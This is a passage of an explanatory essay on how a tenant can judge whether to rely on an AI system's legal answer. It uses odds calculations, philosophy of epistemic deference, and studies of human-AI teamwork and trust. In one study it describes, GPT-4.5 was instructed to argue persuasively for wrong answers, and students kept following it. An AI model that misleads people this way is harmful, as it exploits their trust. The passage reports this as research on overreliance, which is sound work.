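A debate with several rounds may work better than one speech on each side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about Covid-19 after either an AI debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, but the gain was about 15% for people who already held mainstream views and about 5% for sceptics.

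The tenant can set up a debate by asking one AI system to argue that the clause is enforceable and another to argue that it isn't, then having each answer the other. Both should quote the exact words of any statute or decision they rely on. The tenant can ignore how well they write and look for the points on which they still disagree. If they disagree only about whether a statute covers leases signed before a certain date, the tenant can read the section on dates or ask a lawyer that one question. But two systems with overlapping errors may both miss a new law, and then neither will mention it.

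## Combining the evidence and deciding how far to rely on the answer

The tenant has a test score, a second system's agreement and a cited statute, and must now decide whether to leave the flat based on the AI's answer or pay a lawyer first. The tenant can use odds to combine the evidence into one figure, then compare the harm a mistake would cause with the time and money another check would take.

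### The lease calculation

The test score, discounted for the chance that the tenant's lease differs from the tested ones, gave an 84.5% chance that the answer is right, or odds of about 5.5 to 1. Agreement from a second system that makes some of the same errors multiplies the odds by 1.5. The tenant then opens the statute and finds that it supports the answer. If cited pages support 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 2.

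Suppose also that a housing lawyer is right 97% of the time and charges £150, and that acting on a wrong answer would cost the tenant £2,000. If the tenant always follows the lawyer when the lawyer and the system disagree, the chance of a mistake falls to 3%. Before the fee, the lawyer's advice is therefore worth

expected benefit = (chance that the AI's answer is wrong − 0.03) × loss

| Evidence so far | Odds | Chance that the answer is right | Lawyer's benefit if the loss is £2,000 | Lawyer's benefit if the loss is £10,000 |
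|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted test score | 5.5 to 1 | 84.5% | £250 | £1,250 |
| Second system agrees | 8.2 to 1 | 89% | £158 | £790 |
| Statute supports the answer | 16 to 1 | 94% | £55 | £276 |

Before reading the statute, the tenant should pay for the lawyer, because the advice is worth £158, slightly more than the £150 fee. After a few minutes' reading, the advice is worth less than the fee, so the tenant should no longer pay for it. With £10,000 at stake, the lawyer is worth the fee both before and after the tenant reads the statute.

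If the page had not supported the answer, the odds that the answer was right would have fallen to about 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and consulting the lawyer would have been worth about £740.

The tenant can find out the fee and the size of the deposit, and has counted the right answers in the test, but the other figures are estimates or assumptions. Assuming that the lawyer is right 97% of the time is generous, since the lawyers in Vals AI's study scored 69% on legal research questions without AI, although a specialist should do better on a narrow question. This assumption affects the decision only before the source check, when a lawyer who was right 96% of the time would be worth £138, which is less than the fee. After the check, even a lawyer who was never wrong would be worth only £115.

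The starting figure matters more. The tenant's rough estimates gave a range of 62.5% to 93.5%. At 62.5%, the lawyer would still be worth £273 after both checks. The lawyer would be worth less than £150 if the starting figure were above about 74%, so the tenant only has to judge whether it is above or below 74%.

The calculation also leaves out other help a lawyer can give, such as negotiating with the landlord, and it treats every pound as equally important. Someone who couldn't pay next month's rent after losing £2,000 may sensibly pay £150 to reduce the risk of that loss from 6% to 3%.

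### Counting the same evidence twice

The tenant can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one measures what the new evidence adds to the evidence already counted. If the tenant had treated the second system as fully independent, its agreement would have multiplied the odds by 4 and made the final chance 98% instead of 94%. The answer would then have seemed more reliable than the lawyer's, and the tenant, with £10,000 at stake, would have gone without advice worth £276.

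The statute can cause the same problem. If both systems searched the web and copied the page that the tenant later opened, their agreement may add nothing to what the page shows. Together, the two pieces of evidence then have a ratio of 2 instead of 3, which gives a 92% chance and raises the lawyer's benefit to £108. That is still less than the fee, so the mistake would be harmless here.

### Replacing your own reasons or weighing them

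The calculation gives no weight to the tenant's own opinion about the clause. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who defers to a better source should still give any weight to their own reasons.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that when people conscientiously judge that a source is more likely than they are to reach the truth about a question, its verdict should replace their other reasons for belief about it. She calls this pre-emption, and adapts it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. She allows that an object such as a GPS system can be authoritative in this way, though she thinks trust between people adds something important.

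*Epistemic Authority*, a review of her 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes a further condition, that the reason to believe an authority doesn't depend on what the authority believes. The tenant can apply this by asking whether they would have accepted either answer from the system. If they would have accepted "the clause is unenforceable" but rejected "the clause is enforceable", they are believing what they hope is true.

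The best argument for pre-emption comes from track records. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a layperson gets 55 right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 47 questions, of which the system gets 36 right and the layperson 11. If the layperson follows their own opinion in a third of these disagreements, chosen at random, they lose 12 right answers and gain about 4. They score about 72, but would have scored 80 by ignoring their own opinion and always accepting the system's answer.

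The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that a person can also suspend judgement, which avoids the worst outcome, a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, so following it whether it believes, disbelieves or suspends judgement still gives the better record. She accepts that someone who cares more about avoiding error than about finding the truth may reasonably suspend judgement more often.

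Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the same argument when it is applied to AI. The argument is that some systems outperform experts in narrow fields and don't get tired, so replacing one's own reasons with their verdicts seems even more sensible, especially for a layperson who has no relevant reasons. Lange objects that a system with an excellent record may look infallible, and a user may assume that its answer reflects facts it never received. The system also gives wrong answers without any sign of doubt, and it may give no reasons to replace the ones the user has set aside.

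Lange's alternative, a total-evidence view, treats the system's answer as a weighty reason to add to the user's others. By default the user still defers, but they should withhold or reconsider deference in four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
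4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The track-record argument doesn't refute this view, because it is an objection only to weighing reasons badly. In the example, the layperson's opinion has a likelihood ratio of only 55/45, or about 1.2. When the layperson disagrees with the system, the odds that the system is right fall from 4:1 to about 3.3:1, or from 80% to about 77%. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly still follows the system every time, with slightly less confidence when they disagree. Pre-emption is safer only for people who would otherwise give their own opinion too much weight.

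Others criticise pre-emption as a general rule. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that it would require a layperson who already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons, to discard good reasons for a true belief. Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's.

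In the lease case, pre-emption works well for the tenant's legal hunches, because a feeling that the clause is unfair is a poor guide to what a court would do. But suppose the landlord once wrote in an email that the tenant could leave early, and the tenant didn't mention this to the system. Under Lange's fourth condition, the tenant shouldn't defer yet, and can add the email to the question and ask again. A defender of pre-emption could reply that the system has no authority over a case when it lacks some of the facts, but the tenant would still do the same thing.

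The tenant already has evidence on Lange's other conditions. The chance that the lease is unlike the tested ones bears on the first, the errors in the test on the second, and the second system's answer on the third. The views differ more over the statute. If the system's verdict had replaced all the tenant's other reasons, the tenant would have had little reason to read the statute, yet reading it cut the chance of a wrong answer from 11% to 6%. The total-evidence view is therefore the better guide here, provided that the tenant gives almost no weight to their own legal opinion.

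Lange thinks few current systems have earned default deference, because that would require sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice failures. *Caveat Usor* offers a less demanding rule, which lets a person trust an AI system without questioning each answer if they are disposed to stop when signs of unreliability appear. They can't actively search for those signs, because searching is incompatible with trust in this sense. The rule suits a question about when to put out the recycling, but the tenant asking about a £2,000 deposit has good reason to search for signs of unreliability.

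### When people and AI decide together

Most people who consult an AI system make the final decision themselves, and they don't always weigh its answer correctly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

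Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the review used the same design for several tasks, two of which show the difference.

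| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, while people who are poor at it can't tell and overrule the AI in the wrong cases. A layperson asking about a lease is in the same position as the people who judged hotel reviews.

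The combination also came out behind on tasks where people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). It came out slightly ahead on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain could have been due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People and AI together again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most studies didn't test the AI alone.

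AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for this update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and warn that errors may remain. The results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts how a particular person will do with a particular system.

In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the lease case. The tenant can supply the facts, open the sources and decide how serious a mistake would be, and leave the interpretation of the law to the system or a lawyer.

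Experts can also give sources too much weight. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

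When the AI was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, those who saw no support for the AI's answer in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported the AI's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23.

We can also use this study to check the likelihood ratio of 2 in the lease calculation. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians thought the citations supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 when the citations are judged to support the answer and 0.27 when they are not. The tenant's assumption is therefore plausible, but a layperson will probably judge support less well than a dermatologist reading about skin disease. With a ratio of 1.5, the answer would have a 92% chance of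 being right, and consulting the lawyer would be worth about £91.

### Whether trust follows performance

People might be expected to learn from experience how far to trust a system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with psychology students and difficult two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts:

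1. Each student answered 30 questions and stated their confidence in each answer. The average score was about 49%, no better than guessing.
2. The student discussed four of the questions with an advisor, which was the model GPT-4.5 under instructions to argue for a particular answer. For some students it argued for the right answer every time, and for others it never did.
3. In a fifth conversation, the advisor argued against the student's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student changed sides.

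Some students learnt the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how often the advisor persuaded the student in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Learnt the correct answers? | Advisor always right before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
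| One the student had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who weren't given the correct answers followed an advisor that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. The 10-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. Trust started high and fell only when students learnt that the advisor had been wrong.

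The students could partly tell good advice from bad. In the first four conversations, which included questions they felt sure about, false arguments persuaded them less often than true ones. Without feedback, they also rated the unreliable advisor as wrong somewhat more often, but still followed its advice.

The experiment was unusually harsh, since ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to mislead and are rarely wrong every time, and it lasted only five conversations. But it shows why "I've used it for a year and it has always been fine" is weak evidence from someone who never found out which answers were right. The test on past cases is useful because it provides the feedback missing from everyday use.

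When an AI system works alongside an expert, people's trust may respond mainly to the expert. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with an adviser in a simulation. In some versions, the adviser made a mistake and an AI system helped to correct it. People trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but didn't trust the AI more for helping to correct it. In a similar second study, 166 people watched a simulated ultrasound scan, and the combined data showed the same pattern. Each participant saw only one interaction.

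### Whether warnings help

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments were similarly warned that the advisor might not always be correct and told to think critically, but those who received no feedback still followed the unreliable advisor.

In an experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that more detailed warnings about AI's risks reduced trust in language models for health questions, but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on them. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining that confidence. Because the experiment measured people's confidence rather than their decisions, it doesn't show whether the warnings would have led to better decisions.

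*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a trial that examined people's decisions. In it, 400 people answered logic questions and did estimation tasks with AI advice. The trial tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each change reduced overreliance in some conditions, but generally didn't make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some people became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

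Feedback helped the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments, so a user will probably learn more from working through ten past cases with known results than from reading another disclaimer. However, the evidence on feedback and the evidence on disclaimers come from different studies, and it is uncertain whether practice on past cases would improve decisions about new ones.

### An order for the checks

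The tenant can start with the checks that take the least time or money and stop when the next one would take more than it could save. A further check is worth at most the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by the loss a wrong answer would cause. If a mistake would cost £20, even a 15% chance of error justifies spending at most £3 worth of time or money on checking.

1. **Within a few minutes, for almost any question that matters:** ask in neutral words, include the place, the dates and any other facts that might matter, and open the source behind the main claim.
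2. **Within half an hour, if a mistake would cost hundreds of pounds:** ask again in several new conversations, then ask a system from another developer without showing it the first answer.
3. **In an afternoon, if the loss is in the thousands or the same kind of question will come up again:** test the system on past cases, and look for signs that the new question differs from them.
4. **For a fee, if the expected benefit is greater than the price:** ask a lawyer, starting with the exact point on which the sources or systems disagree.

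The tenant should go straight to the lawyer if the loss would be ruinous or irreversible. A missing source or a disagreement between systems is also a reason to recalculate before acting. Reducing the possible loss is sometimes easier than reducing the uncertainty. For example, the tenant could first ask the landlord to agree in writing to return the deposit.
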